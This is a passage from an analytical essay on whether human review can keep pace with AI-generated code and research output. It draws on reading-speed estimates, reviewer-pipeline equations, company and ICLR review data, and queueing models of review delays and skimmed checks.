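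Suppose an agent fixes a bug in 40 steps. The numbers here are invented, but the pattern is ordinary. The agent starts with 20,000 tokens of code and instructions, and each step adds 1,000 tokens of reasoning, commands and results. Counting the full context at every step, the model processes about 1.6 million tokens. The finished fix is 60 lines, or about 600 tokens, so the model processes about 2,600 tokens for each token in the pull request. If the agent makes three attempts and submits only the best, the ratio rises to nearly 8,000 to one.

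No reviewer needs to read the same 20,000 tokens of old code 40 times, but how much of the rest needs review depends on what the review is for. Someone who only wants to know if the fix is right can read the 600 tokens in two minutes, although verifying the fix will take longer. Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent's intermediate steps need supervision too, so they would want a person to read the 40,000 tokens those steps added, which would take about two hours.

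Token totals can also exaggerate the *growth* of the review load. If a new model generates twice as much reasoning before it writes the same 60 lines, tokens rise but the pull request stays the same. The Decoder argues that Google's total mainly reflects computing effort and has grown faster than actual use. Some of Google's figures are evidence against this. Over the year to May 2026, daily requests in its Gemini chatbot app grew more than sevenfold, about as much as Google's token total, while monthly users rose from 400 million to over 900 million. But organisations rarely have to review a question to a chatbot, so the growth in requests is better evidence of rapid growth in use than in review load.

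### How fast people read and check

Human reading speed is much better established. In a 2019 meta-analysis, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert put the average for adults silently reading English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. A token is about three quarters of a word, so this is 317 tokens a minute, or 19,000 an hour. Someone who reads for five hours a day, 220 days a year, gets through about 21 million tokens a year. At that rate a quadrillion tokens would take

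$$\frac{10^{15}}{19{,}000 \times 5 \times 220} \approx 48 \text{ million reader-years}$$

Google processed more than three times that amount in May 2026 alone. Keeping up with it would take about 1.8 billion full-time readers. Pichai said in July that nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year. A trillion tokens would take one full-time reader 48,000 years to read.

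The conversion shows that people can't read everything AI models process, and no plausible correction changes that. Even if only one token in a hundred needed to be read, a quadrillion tokens would take 480,000 reader-years, and the workload would double again within months.

This estimate doesn't measure the world's shortage of reviewers, because most of those tokens need no review and the ones that do need more than reading. If the whole quadrillion came from bug fixes like the one above, the finished changes would contain about 380 billion tokens, and reading them once would take 18,000 reader-years instead of 48 million.

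Careful code inspection is much slower than reading prose. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed several hundred programs that developers had reviewed as part of a structured method for improving their own work. Reviewers who covered 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects. At ten tokens a line, that is 2,000 tokens an hour, about a tenth of ordinary reading speed. At that rate, inspecting all those bug fixes would take about 170,000 reviewer-years.

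The estimated shortage is 48 million, 18,000 or 170,000, depending on which reasonable-looking assumptions we use. The differences come mostly from what we count as output and what we count as a check.

The conversion is more useful for a single project. The OpenAI team that Lopopolo described had about a million lines of code after five months. Reading ten million tokens takes about 525 hours. Three people reading for five hours a day could have done it in seven weeks, which is tedious but possible. Inspecting a million lines at 200 an hour takes 5,000 hours, and in five months the same three people have fewer than 1,400. They could have inspected about 27% of the code if they had spent all their review time on nothing else. (This counts only lines that survived. Code that agents wrote and later replaced would add to the load.)

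Five hours of review a day is also a generous assumption. Few engineers can spend that long on review and still do the rest of their job, and people who only check tend to get worse at it as the day goes on. If the true limit is two and a half hours, every estimate of the number of reviewers in this section doubles. Raising review time from five hours to seven would give an organisation a one-time 40% gain in review capacity. If the load doubles every 18 months, that gain delays the decline in coverage by about nine months.

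### Can organisations add reviewers?

Organisations can add review capacity by hiring, but many checks require someone who knows the material, which limits how much a new hire can help.

Danjou writes that on most teams only one or two senior engineers have their colleagues' trust to review certain parts of the code, and that AI gives those same people more to approve. Consider ten engineers at Mergify's current rate, who submit 27 pull requests a day. If a third of these touch an area that only two of the ten may review, each of the two has 4.5 a day. At 2023's rate it was about 2.2. Now the team hires two good engineers who don't yet know that area. They start submitting pull requests straight away, the total rises to about 32, and the two reviewers have 5.4 each. Until the newcomers have learned enough to review there themselves, hiring has made the shortage worse. (The team size and the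 one-third share are made up.)

A company can shorten this period by hiring people who only review, or by having newcomers spend their first months reading code before they write any. Both cost money and produce nothing visible, so they are easy to put off.

Gan found that peer reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. But reviews became shorter after 2022, and reviewers reported less confidence in their judgements. Gan doesn't claim that AI caused this, and a short review can be a good one. Still, these changes would fit with the conference having kept up its numbers partly by recruiting people who had less time or knew less about each paper.

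An interview in *Beyond Detection* (2026) supports that reading. One of the 14 researchers interviewed about AI in peer review said that the reviewer shortage has led organisers to approach junior people, "who may not have the experience or guidance to know what's acceptable." This is one person's account, but *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) likewise describes the pool of *qualified* reviewers as growing more slowly than scientific output. A conference could therefore have enough reviewers in total but too few qualified ones.

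Scientific output is growing slowly compared with token output. Achim cites a 2025 estimate that researchers who adopt language models produce 24% to 89% more manuscripts, depending on the field and the researcher. Adopting the tools raises each researcher's output once, so submissions grow quickly while adoption spreads and then level off, unless better models bring further increases. A scientific field might therefore recover by recruiting reviewers steadily for a few years, but a software company whose review load doubles every 18 months would have to double its qualified reviewers just as often.

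### Where qualified reviewers come from

A company can fill a gap by hiring senior people from its competitors, but this adds nothing to the total number of them. The total depends on how many juniors entered the field years earlier. Gan writes this as

$$S_{t+1} = (1-\delta_S)\,S_t + \mu\,N_{t-L}$$

$S_t$ is the number of senior evaluators in year $t$, and a fraction $\delta_S$ of them leaves each year. $N_{t-L}$ is the number of juniors who entered $L$ years earlier, and $\mu$ is the rate at which they become seniors.

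Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior evaluators and loses 3.3% of them a year, the rate in Gan's illustration, so it needs 33 replacements a year. Suppose also that the lag $L$ is ten years. If every firm doubled its junior hiring tomorrow, the number of seniors would stay at 1,000 for a decade and then rise to 1,033 a year later. That increase is negligible compared with output that doubles in months or even a couple of years. The equation therefore gives a good reason to treat the supply of experts as flat in a short forecast, even if employers respond to the shortage at once.

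Gan worries about the opposite case, in which firms hire fewer juniors because AI does their work. If junior hiring falls by 30%, the number of seniors stays the same for ten years. After that, only 23 people a year become seniors to replace the 33 who leave. The number of seniors falls to 990 in the first year of the decline and about 914 after ten years of it, and eventually approaches 700. A firm that cut its junior hiring would see lower costs and no loss of review capacity for the first ten years. By the time the loss appeared, the firm couldn't quickly undo it, because hiring more juniors would also take ten years to add seniors.

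A further equation describes how good each evaluator is:

$$s^V_{t+1} = (1-\delta_V)\,s^V_t + \Phi(\lambda\, e_t\, s^*_t)$$

Here $s^V_t$ is a person's skill at judging work, which fades at the rate $\delta_V$ without practice. People get that practice from producing work, which Gan calls execution. Execution makes up a share $e_t$ of the job, and $s^*_t$ is the amount of it that people still do themselves. The factor $\lambda$ scales that amount, and the function $\Phi$ converts it into skill. A programmer who has spent years finding out why her own code failed knows where to look for faults in someone else's. If agents write the code, $s^*_t$ falls and she gets less of that practice.

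Total capacity is the number of seniors times their average skill, so the effects of a fall in number and a fall in skill multiply. If 914 of 1,000 seniors remain and each is 10% less skilled than before, capacity falls by about 18%.

Gan expects the loss of skill to be delayed too, until people who trained with less practice become senior. But if the skill equation also holds for people who are already senior, their judgement would start to fade as soon as they stopped doing the work themselves. This would resemble the loss of skill that Reid and colleagues warn of in overloaded reviewers.

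The weakest assumption is that people learn to judge work mainly by producing it. Juniors might learn as much by checking what agents produce, particularly if they see many more examples and someone experienced goes through their mistakes with them. Then $\Phi$ should depend on reviewing as well as execution, and the decline would be smaller or might not occur. Reading other people's solutions probably doesn't fully replace solving problems, but no one has watched a generation of programmers train this way.

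Some evidence points to the drop in junior employment that would start the process. Gan cites Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to others after late 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied the records of about 65 million US workers. At firms that advertised for people to introduce generative AI, junior employment fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, because the firms hired fewer juniors, not because more juniors left. Senior employment showed no break in trend.

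AI may not be the cause. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely those whose work people can do from home. Once they accounted for remote work, the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Gan's own test found no fall in young people's employment, though his survey data leave out people who never got a first job in the occupation. He also found that execution-heavy occupations had been growing more slowly than others since at least 2012, and that this did not change after 2022.

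The prediction of fewer or worse evaluators remains untested because Gan's data end in 2025, when the juniors whom firms hired or turned away after 2022 were still years from seniority. A fall in the number of senior people wouldn't show that lost practice is causing harm, because it would follow from any model in which seniors start out as juniors. To show that, researchers would have to find that the remaining evaluators had become worse at catching errors.

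## What has happened to coverage where it has been measured?

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review coverage fell from 89% to 68% as AI use spread, less than half the drop the simplest model predicts. At ICLR, the machine-learning conference, the number of reviews per paper hasn't fallen. In both places, though, the reviews seem to have become less thorough.

### A company that set out to double its output

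The company sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They reached that target in April 2026, according to an analysis of the company's internal records by He and colleagues. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

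Little changed when the target was announced. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI tools, then kept rising with practice and had roughly doubled after nine months. Reviewers' workload therefore grew over most of a year, and the company had time to respond.

Between January–April 2025 and April 2026, the company's total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. Output per developer only doubled, so the number of active developers must have grown by about half. The number of reviewers also grew by half, so the growth in staff did not reduce the load on each reviewer. That load doubled in about 13 months, counting from early 2025 rather than from the start of the records in January 2024. At Mergify, the projected doubling time was 18 months.

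As human coverage fell, the share of pull requests that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Automated review overtook human review shortly after the chief technology officer set the target.

He and colleagues also separate reviews with a comment written by a person from silent approvals, in which the reviewer only clicked to accept. The share of pull requests with a commented review fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with only a silent approval stayed near 50%. The median reviewer left about three commented reviews a month throughout, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals at the end as at the start.

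By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. AI authorship doesn't seem to have made reviewers more likely to skip a pull request, since the AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review as others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

### Testing the fixed-speed model

Suppose each reviewer had gone on covering the same number of pull requests a month. Coverage would then have fallen in proportion to the load:

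$$89\% \times \frac{1.5}{3.1} \approx 43\%$$

The actual figure was 68%, so each reviewer was covering about 1.6 times as many pull requests as before.

The measurement periods may not match exactly, because both growth figures start from the average for January to April 2025, but He and colleagues don't give a starting month for the 89%. If coverage had already fallen to 80% by early 2025, the prediction would be 39% and each reviewer would have covered 1.8 times as many. If it had been 95%, the prediction would be 46% and the ratio 1.5. So a mismatch of a few months is unlikely to explain why the prediction was wrong.

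The model does much better if we apply it to each kind of review separately:

| Share of pull requests with | Start | Fixed-speed prediction | April 2026 | Change per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 43% | 68% | 1.6 times |
| a commented review | 39% | 19% | 21% | 1.1 times |
| a silent approval only | 50% | 24% | about 50% | about 2 times |

(He and colleagues round these shares, so the April figures don't quite add up.)

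Commented reviews fell almost as if everyone had worked at a fixed speed, and nearly all the coverage above the prediction came from silent approvals. The simple model is therefore off by 25 percentage points if silent approvals count as reviews, but by only about two if a review must include a comment. The data cover one company and one period, so the close match could be partly luck, but it is consistent with the idea that careful attention is the scarce resource.

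Token growth would have been a very poor guide to coverage here. Spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, from \$42 to \$856 a month, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7 times. With the twentyfold figure, the formula above would have predicted coverage below 7%.

### More hours or quicker reviews?

Reviewers can cover more pull requests by spending more hours on review or less time on each one. He and colleagues have no record of review hours, so they can't separate the two directly.

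Reviewers may have had time to spare at the start. Coverage was 89% then, but a team may leave trivial changes unreviewed even when it has time for them. If the reviewers were using only 63% of their available review time in early 2025, they could have reached 68% coverage a year later without hurrying. Agents were also writing most of the code by then, which should have freed some hours for reading it. Longer working hours probably contributed little, since developers were active on about 15 days a month, up from 14, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

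I doubt that spare time explains most of the increase, however.

 

Reviewers more likely sped up their reviews than found more hours for them. If they had spent more hours on the same kind of review, their commented reviews should also have risen 1.6 times, but those rose only 1.1 times. The slowest tenth of pull requests also took longer and longer to finish during 2025, which would be unlikely if reviewers had a lot of spare time.

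A quicker review isn't always worse, because a human reviewer may have nothing left to write if software has already pointed out the obvious problems and the author has fixed them. But the AI-written changes don't seem to have needed less discussion. After the company set its target, they drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

The pull requests also got bigger. The median grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the average grew by about 16%. If reviewers didn't favour the shorter changes, each reviewer was covering about 1.8 times as many lines of code as before.

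Company policy also affected the 68%. Towards the end of the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, with no person involved. Before the surge, nine in ten of the changes that a person reviewed and commented on were finished within about 63 hours. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because fewer changes went through this slower kind of review. If it had required human review, coverage would have been higher, but the queue would have been longer.

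Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and authors who had merged an AI-written change were not disproportionately likely to follow it with a bug fix. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out a slower one, because these measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain.

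### What reviewers say about keeping up

A survey at a much larger company suggests that the pattern isn't limited to one firm. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a multinational software company and collected 2,590 survey responses there in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of the respondents who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier.

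In the same survey, 47% of respondents said they now more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. Pressure to review faster was more common for 42% and less common for 13%, and changes that were too large were more common for 60% and less common for 13%. One interviewee said of the people who send him work that "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

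Missed reviews showed no such trend. 19% of respondents said that pull requests they had wanted to review were merged without them more often than before, and 14% said less often, a difference small enough to be chance. This fits the other company's record, where the number of reviews held up better than their depth. The survey answers are weak evidence about coverage, though, because nobody would report missing a pull request they never wanted to review.

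Respondents also seem to have both found more hours for review and spent less time on each change. About a third said they were setting aside more time for review, while 57% said they had become more selective about what they looked at within a pull request. Most (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards design and intent and away from low-level details. That is a sensible division of labour if software reliably catches mistakes in the details. Otherwise, a change can count as reviewed although no one has checked whether its lines are right.

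The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, or one to two hours a day, far less than the five hours a day assumed in the earlier reading-time estimates.

Respondents who had used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't, probably because overloaded people are more likely to try it. Most respondents still thought AI had made their reviews better and faster. Both can be true if the added volume took more time than the tools saved. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, so they had little reason to play down the benefits.

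These are self-reports from the 9% of invited developers who responded, and people who find review painful may have been more likely to respond. The interview and survey results also differ in places. The interviewees, most of whom Newman and colleagues picked for their heavy review loads, complained of authors who repeated mistakes and mishandled feedback. The randomly sampled survey respondents said these problems occurred less often than before, but a company's average can hide the difficulties of a few heavily loaded reviewers.

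### Why ICLR still gets four reviews per paper

ICLR had 1,565 reviewed submissions in 2019 and 19,474 in 2026, according to Gan. The number of reviews rose 16-fold over the same period, from 4,764 to 75,859. Reviews per paper rose from 3.0 in 2019 to 3.9 in 2021 and have stayed near four since. If the number of reviews had stayed at its 2019 level, each paper in 2026 would have received about a quarter of a review.

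The simple model failed at the software company because each reviewer got through more work. It fails at ICLR because review capacity grew as fast as the number of papers, so the net growth rate was about zero.

ICLR recruited enough reviewers to keep pace with submissions from 2021 to 2024, before it had a rule requiring authors to review. The growth of the field probably helped, since it brings in new authors, many of whom can also review. The rule came in 2025. Every submission must now have at least one author registered to review three or more papers, and anyone with three or more submissions must review at least six.

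The rule may well have mattered in 2025 and 2026. If a different author registered for each paper, it would supply three of the roughly four reviews that each paper gets, and that supply would grow with submissions. It can supply fewer because one person may be an author of several papers. Someone who has five submissions and writes six reviews supplies only 1.2 reviews per paper. AI could therefore weaken the arrangement by helping each author write more papers, since submissions would then grow without the new reviewers that new authors bring.

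Review quality is harder to judge. The average review grew from 404 words in 2019 to a peak of 507 in 2022. In 2026 it was 439 words, 13% below the peak but still longer than in 2019, and it had recovered slightly since 2024 even as submissions kept rising. Length is also becoming a poor measure of effort, because a reviewer can ask a language model to write more.

Reviewers' average confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a scale of one to five. Most of that fall had happened by the 2023 conference, whose reviews were written before ChatGPT was released, so generative AI can't have caused much of it. Recruiting less expert reviewers might have lowered average confidence, but Gan's data don't establish that.

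Gan also compared review scores with how often other researchers later cited each paper. For papers based on mathematical proofs, the correlation fell from 0.55 in the 2019–2023 conferences to 0.38 in 2024–2025, and for papers based on benchmark tests it fell from 0.56 to 0.37. Reviewers may have become worse at recognising influential work, or the drop could equally reflect the papers' age, since the recent ones have had little time to collect citations.

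About half of ICLR's submissions make claims that someone could in principle check by rerunning the code, but the conference doesn't do this. Its review coverage is therefore complete if review means reading the paper, but close to zero if it means reproducing the results.

### Obliging authors to review elsewhere

ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on computational linguistics, has also turned to its authors for reviews. Its *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025) allowed it to call on any qualified author, which it expected to reduce the average load. To qualify, an author needed at least two papers at the main venues in the field and a third there or at a major AI venue. Seven months later, its *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025) required all authors to register as reviewers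 or as the area chairs who oversee them. It would reject papers without review if their authors failed to register, or to complete a checklist by the deadline. Reviewers who didn't submit their reviews on time would lose access to the reviews of their own papers and might face further penalties.

Submissions then jumped from about 10,000 in the previous cycle to more than 17,000 in the latest, according to reports mentioned in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog. If many of the extra papers came from newcomers, compulsory registration would have added many inexperienced people to the reviewer list.

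Jessica also describes how poor review could increase the load. When reviews become less reliable, a weak paper is more likely to get through by luck, so people have more reason to submit weak papers. The extra submissions then add to reviewers' workload. The simplest model leaves this out, because in that model the growth of output doesn't depend on how well anyone checks it.

### A forecast that peer review would break

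Hahnel argued in *Have we already hit the peer review breaking point?* (2025) that peer review would become "mathematically impossible remarkably quickly". He started from a figure he had heard at a conference, that the publisher Elsevier had received 3.5 million submissions, 600,000 more than the year before. He called this growth of 17%, but 17% is the increase as a share of the new total. Measured against the previous year's 2.9 million, submissions grew by about 21%.

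The rest of the argument overstates the problem. Hahnel considers a tenfold increase in publications within five years, which would require growth of 58% a year. At 21% a year, publications would grow 2.6-fold in five years and take about 12 years to grow tenfold.

Even the tenfold case looks feasible, though it would demand a lot from people who review for free. He estimates that it would require 200 to 300 million reviews a year, which he says is more than all the world's researchers could write if they did nothing else. But he also estimates that there are 20 million potential reviewers, so each would need to write 10 to 15 reviews a year. If a review takes six hours (an assumed figure), that is about two weeks of work.

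Hahnel himself points out that publishers in 2000 might have thought a fourfold increase in articles unmanageable. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) reports a similar increase in research outputs registered with Crossref, an organisation that indexes them, from 2.28 million in 2004 to 10.12 million in 2024.

Growth has since sped up. Journals that use the ScholarOne submission system received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. At that rate, submissions would grow tenfold in about eight years, which is slower than in Hahnel's scenario but much faster than in the past.

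A worldwide average is also a poor guide to whether an editor can find two willing reviewers who know a particular subject. The Scholarly Kitchen article's author once waited ten months for comments on a manuscript, and in that time the editor obtained only one review.

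## What happens when work must wait for a reviewer?

An editor who can't find reviewers usually holds the manuscript until someone agrees to read it. A software company can hold a code change in the same way, or it can merge the change unread. An organisation whose AI output exceeds its review capacity has four options: release the excess unreviewed, let it wait, throw it away (or stop producing it), or get people to review faster.

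The team of thirty reviewers described earlier can check 600 items a week, and its agents double their output every year. After one year the agents produce 800 items a week, 200 more than the reviewers can check. The team could release those 200 unreviewed, which would leave coverage at 75%, or hold them, which would add 200 items to the backlog each week. It could also pause enough agents to bring output back to 600, or ask reviewers to spend a quarter less time on each item. Most organisations probably do several of these at once. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers sped up, but more changes still went in unreviewed.

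Under a strict review gate, no work is released until someone has reviewed it, so a shortage of reviewers causes delay and lost output. If the example team holds everything it can't check, its backlog grows to about 2,000 items after one year, 31,000 after two and 120,000 after three. Thirty reviewers would need almost four years to clear 120,000 items, even if the agents stopped producing work that day.

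A sensible manager would not let the queue get that long. While code waits, other people also change the files it touches, and someone then has to rework it. The team would rather limit its agents or discard old items, so in the long run a gate mainly reduces output. The team releases 600 items a week in the third year, the same as in the second, although by the end its agents could produce 3,200.

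The order of review also matters. If reviewers always take the newest item first, the average delay for approved changes will look acceptable, but older items may never be reviewed. Those items are effectively discarded without anyone deciding to reject them.

### Why waits grow before capacity runs out

Work can wait even when a team has enough reviewers. Pull requests arrive in clusters, some take much longer to check than others, and reviewers can't use yesterday's idle hours to check today's work. Queueing theory describes this with an arrival rate, the number of items that come in per hour, and a service rate, the number the team can check per hour. Utilisation, $\rho$, is the arrival rate divided by the service rate, or the share of their available time that reviewers are busy.

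Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result to teams that check AI work. They treat the team as a single server and assume that items arrive at random. The average wait before anyone starts on an item is then

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1+c^2}{2} \times \tau$$

$\tau$ is the average time an item takes, and $c^2$ measures how much that time varies (the variance divided by the square of the mean). The first factor makes waits rise steeply with utilisation, since it is 1 at 50% utilisation, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. The formula no longer applies at 100% or above, because the backlog keeps growing.

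The thirty reviewers were busy 67% of the time at the start and 94% after six months. This raises the first factor from 2 to about 16, so in this model waits grow roughly eightfold while coverage stays at 100%.

Agents could make waits even longer by submitting work in bursts. If they run overnight and forty pull requests are waiting in the morning, most of those requests will wait for hours, even if the reviewers' average utilisation is moderate.

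### Counting the rework

Reviewing the draft is only part of the human time that AI-produced work takes, since some errors escape review and come back later as repairs. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore count both. If a reviewer spends $r$ hours on a draft, an error escapes with probability $p$, and fixing it later takes $R$ hours on average, then each task takes

$$\tau = r + pR$$

hours of human time. With $\lambda$ tasks arriving per hour and a team that supplies $C$ hours of attention per hour, the queue is stable only if

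$$\lambda\,(r + pR) < C$$

How quickly the AI writes the draft doesn't appear in this condition at all.

In their illustration, doing a task by hand takes one hour. With AI, a reviewer spends half an hour on the draft, and 15% of drafts come back. The average is 0.85 hours, which implies that each returned draft takes about two hours and twenty minutes to repair. The table applies their formula to a team that supplies one hour of attention per hour:

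| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait, by hand | Average wait, with AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 hours | 0.7 hours |
| 0.8 | 2.2 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 0.95 | 10.5 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 1.1 | grows without limit | 13.8 hours |
| 1.2 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

At low volume, AI makes people wait longer even though it saves time on the average task. Most drafts take half an hour, but an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, AI shortens the wait because the team is busy enough for the average saving to matter more than these delays.

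The highest arrival rate the team can sustain rises from 1 task an hour to about 1.18. So an AI that writes every draft without using any human time lets the team handle only about 18% more work. If drafts that take no human time lead people to submit 20% more tasks, the backlog grows without limit. Bartolucci and Vivo compare the two methods at the same arrival rate, so their comparison leaves out any such increase in submissions.

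The saving is also fragile. If 22% of drafts came back instead of 15%, the AI route would take more human time than doing the work by hand. All these parameters are illustrative. To apply the condition, a company would have to record how long people spend repairing approved work as well as approving it, and few are likely to do this already.

### What several hundred software firms did

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' work, to study the effect of coding agents. Firms adopted agents at different times, which let them compare how firms changed after adoption. In the August version of the working paper, which covers 718 firms, they found that reviews took longer and drew more comments, and that reviewers required revisions to a larger share of changes. They also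 found that much of the gain in coding never reached finished software.

The paper's November update uses data up to August 2026 from 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers. The November figures below come from Woodruff's summary, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). The August figures come from press reports, including Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026).

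| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline significance |
| Time from submission | +49% (to merging) | +56.1% (to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The pattern is the same in both versions, but the estimates changed a lot in three months. The later data include newer agents and a somewhat different set of firms, and either could explain the change. Comparing firms that use agents with firms that don't also gets harder over time, because 95% of the firms had adopted agents by March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*.

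TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that, in the August version, the average time to merge a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. If the queue is roughly steady, the number of open pull requests equals the number submitted per day times the average number of days each stays open. A firm that used to submit ten a day would have had about 70 open. With 23% more submissions and the longer delay, it would have about 129.

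Firms responded by moving labour from coding to review. According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. If total labour stayed the same and engineers did only these two tasks, review would have grown from about a third of their work to about half. Review labour rose almost exactly as much as the number of lines, so people may have spent about as long reviewing each line as before.

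At these firms, reviewers commented more and sent more code back. After reading the paper, Woodruff withdrew his claim from a few days earlier that most teams respond to much more code by approving it without real scrutiny. But at the company He et al. studied, approvals without comments doubled per reviewer, while reviews with comments barely rose.

The load on each reviewer may explain much of the difference. In the August version, pull requests rose by 23% and the share of employees who review rose by 14%, with no significant change in total employment. Pull requests per reviewer therefore rose by only about 8%, compared with about 100% at the company He and colleagues studied.

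An 8% increase can still cause long delays. If reviewers were busy for 80% of the time they had set aside for review, the increase would raise that to 86%, and waits would be nearly 60% longer according to the queue formula. Chen and Stratton's data don't show how busy the reviewers were, so this is only a possible explanation for the delays. More rounds of revision would also make the delays longer.

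Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, even though the firms were merging more code. This is encouraging, and consistent with reviewers catching many of the extra faults. But Woodruff points out that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that counting bug reports is very different from counting service failures, which the paper has no data on. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites slightly worse results from a 2025 study by Faros AI, another analytics company. In that study, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, took 91% longer to review them and had 9% more bugs. These teams may differ from others in many ways, so AI may not have caused the increase in bugs.

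Hiring may not shorten the queue quickly. Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the November data. This is consistent with Danjou's complaint that only one or two engineers on a team can approve changes to certain parts of the code.

### Why finished output levels off

Chen and Stratton also simulated the years to 2031. According to Woodruff, software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its present pace. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Over five years, these increases average about 10% and 35% a year.

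The size of the gap between the two scenarios is very uncertain, because both figures depend on a model fitted to the first years of agent use and the estimated effect on completed tasks changed from undetectable to 13.7% between versions. A large gap is still plausible, because faster coding adds little when people can't approve the result. Infobae also reports that the economists think much of the bottleneck could disappear if AI-written code improved enough to need less manual review, though their data didn't yet show such an improvement.

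Woodruff worries about what executives will do with the larger number. A company can lower its average approval time by making changes smaller and tests better, or by setting a target and letting people meet it by reading less.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar loss between writing code and releasing it. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted successive kinds of AI tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised coding activity by 40%, according to a summary from MIT Sloan. With later tools, including agents that work alone, the gain reached 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the economists found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

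They attribute the loss to human steps in the production chain and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. If AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, firms use only about 2.5% more AI per unit of human effort. At an elasticity of zero, the two would have to be used in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines. Above one, enough AI could replace people entirely.

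A standard production function shows what 0.25 means for output. With AI effort $A$, human effort $H$ and equal weights on both (an assumption made here for simplicity), output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent of $-3$ comes from $(0.25-1)/0.25$. If AI and human effort both start at one, doubling AI effort raises output by 21%, and increasing it tenfold raises output by 26%. Further increases add almost nothing. With an elasticity of one instead of 0.25, the same two changes would raise output by 41% and 216%. To get past the 26% ceiling, a firm has to add human effort or change the process to need less human effort.

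The elasticity describes how people currently work with these tools, and it could rise if software took over steps that people do now. It also covers all human effort, including deciding what to build and preparing a release, so review alone can't explain the whole gap between 180% and 30%. Some of the extra code may also have been experiments that nobody intended to release.

Companies outside software report similar trouble. For *Working with AI* (2026), economists at Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 of its client companies. The problem mentioned most often, 49 times, was the amount of AI output that people had to check, according to Inc. Russia. Yet checking cancelled out the time saved in only 5% of the roughly 300 uses examined, and other stages of the work limited the result in another 6%. Review seems to reduce the gains from AI much more often than it eliminates them, at least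 among paying customers of an AI company.

At one of these companies, employees kept spending more than ten minutes checking each application, although two were supposed to be enough after automation. Inc. Russia presents this as resistance by people who feared losing their jobs. An employee could check thirty applications an hour at two minutes each, but only six at ten minutes each. Whether two minutes is enough depends on how many errors the shorter check misses that the longer one would catch.

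### When busy reviewers check less

A long queue can change how people review. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer first judges how likely a draft is to contain an error, then checks it only if that probability exceeds

$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

$K$ is the loss from an escaped error, and $\kappa$ is how effectively an hour of review finds errors. $\theta$ is the value of the reviewer's time, which rises as the queue grows because each extra minute spent on one draft delays all the others. A rational reviewer therefore skips more drafts when the queue is long and spends less time on each one they do review.

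In the paper's example, when risky drafts become more common, the chance of an error above which reviewers check a draft rises from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers then let through drafts with a 30% chance of an error without checking them. They still check a draft with a 50% chance, but spend about 13 minutes on it instead of 46. This could happen even if the review process records every item as reviewed.

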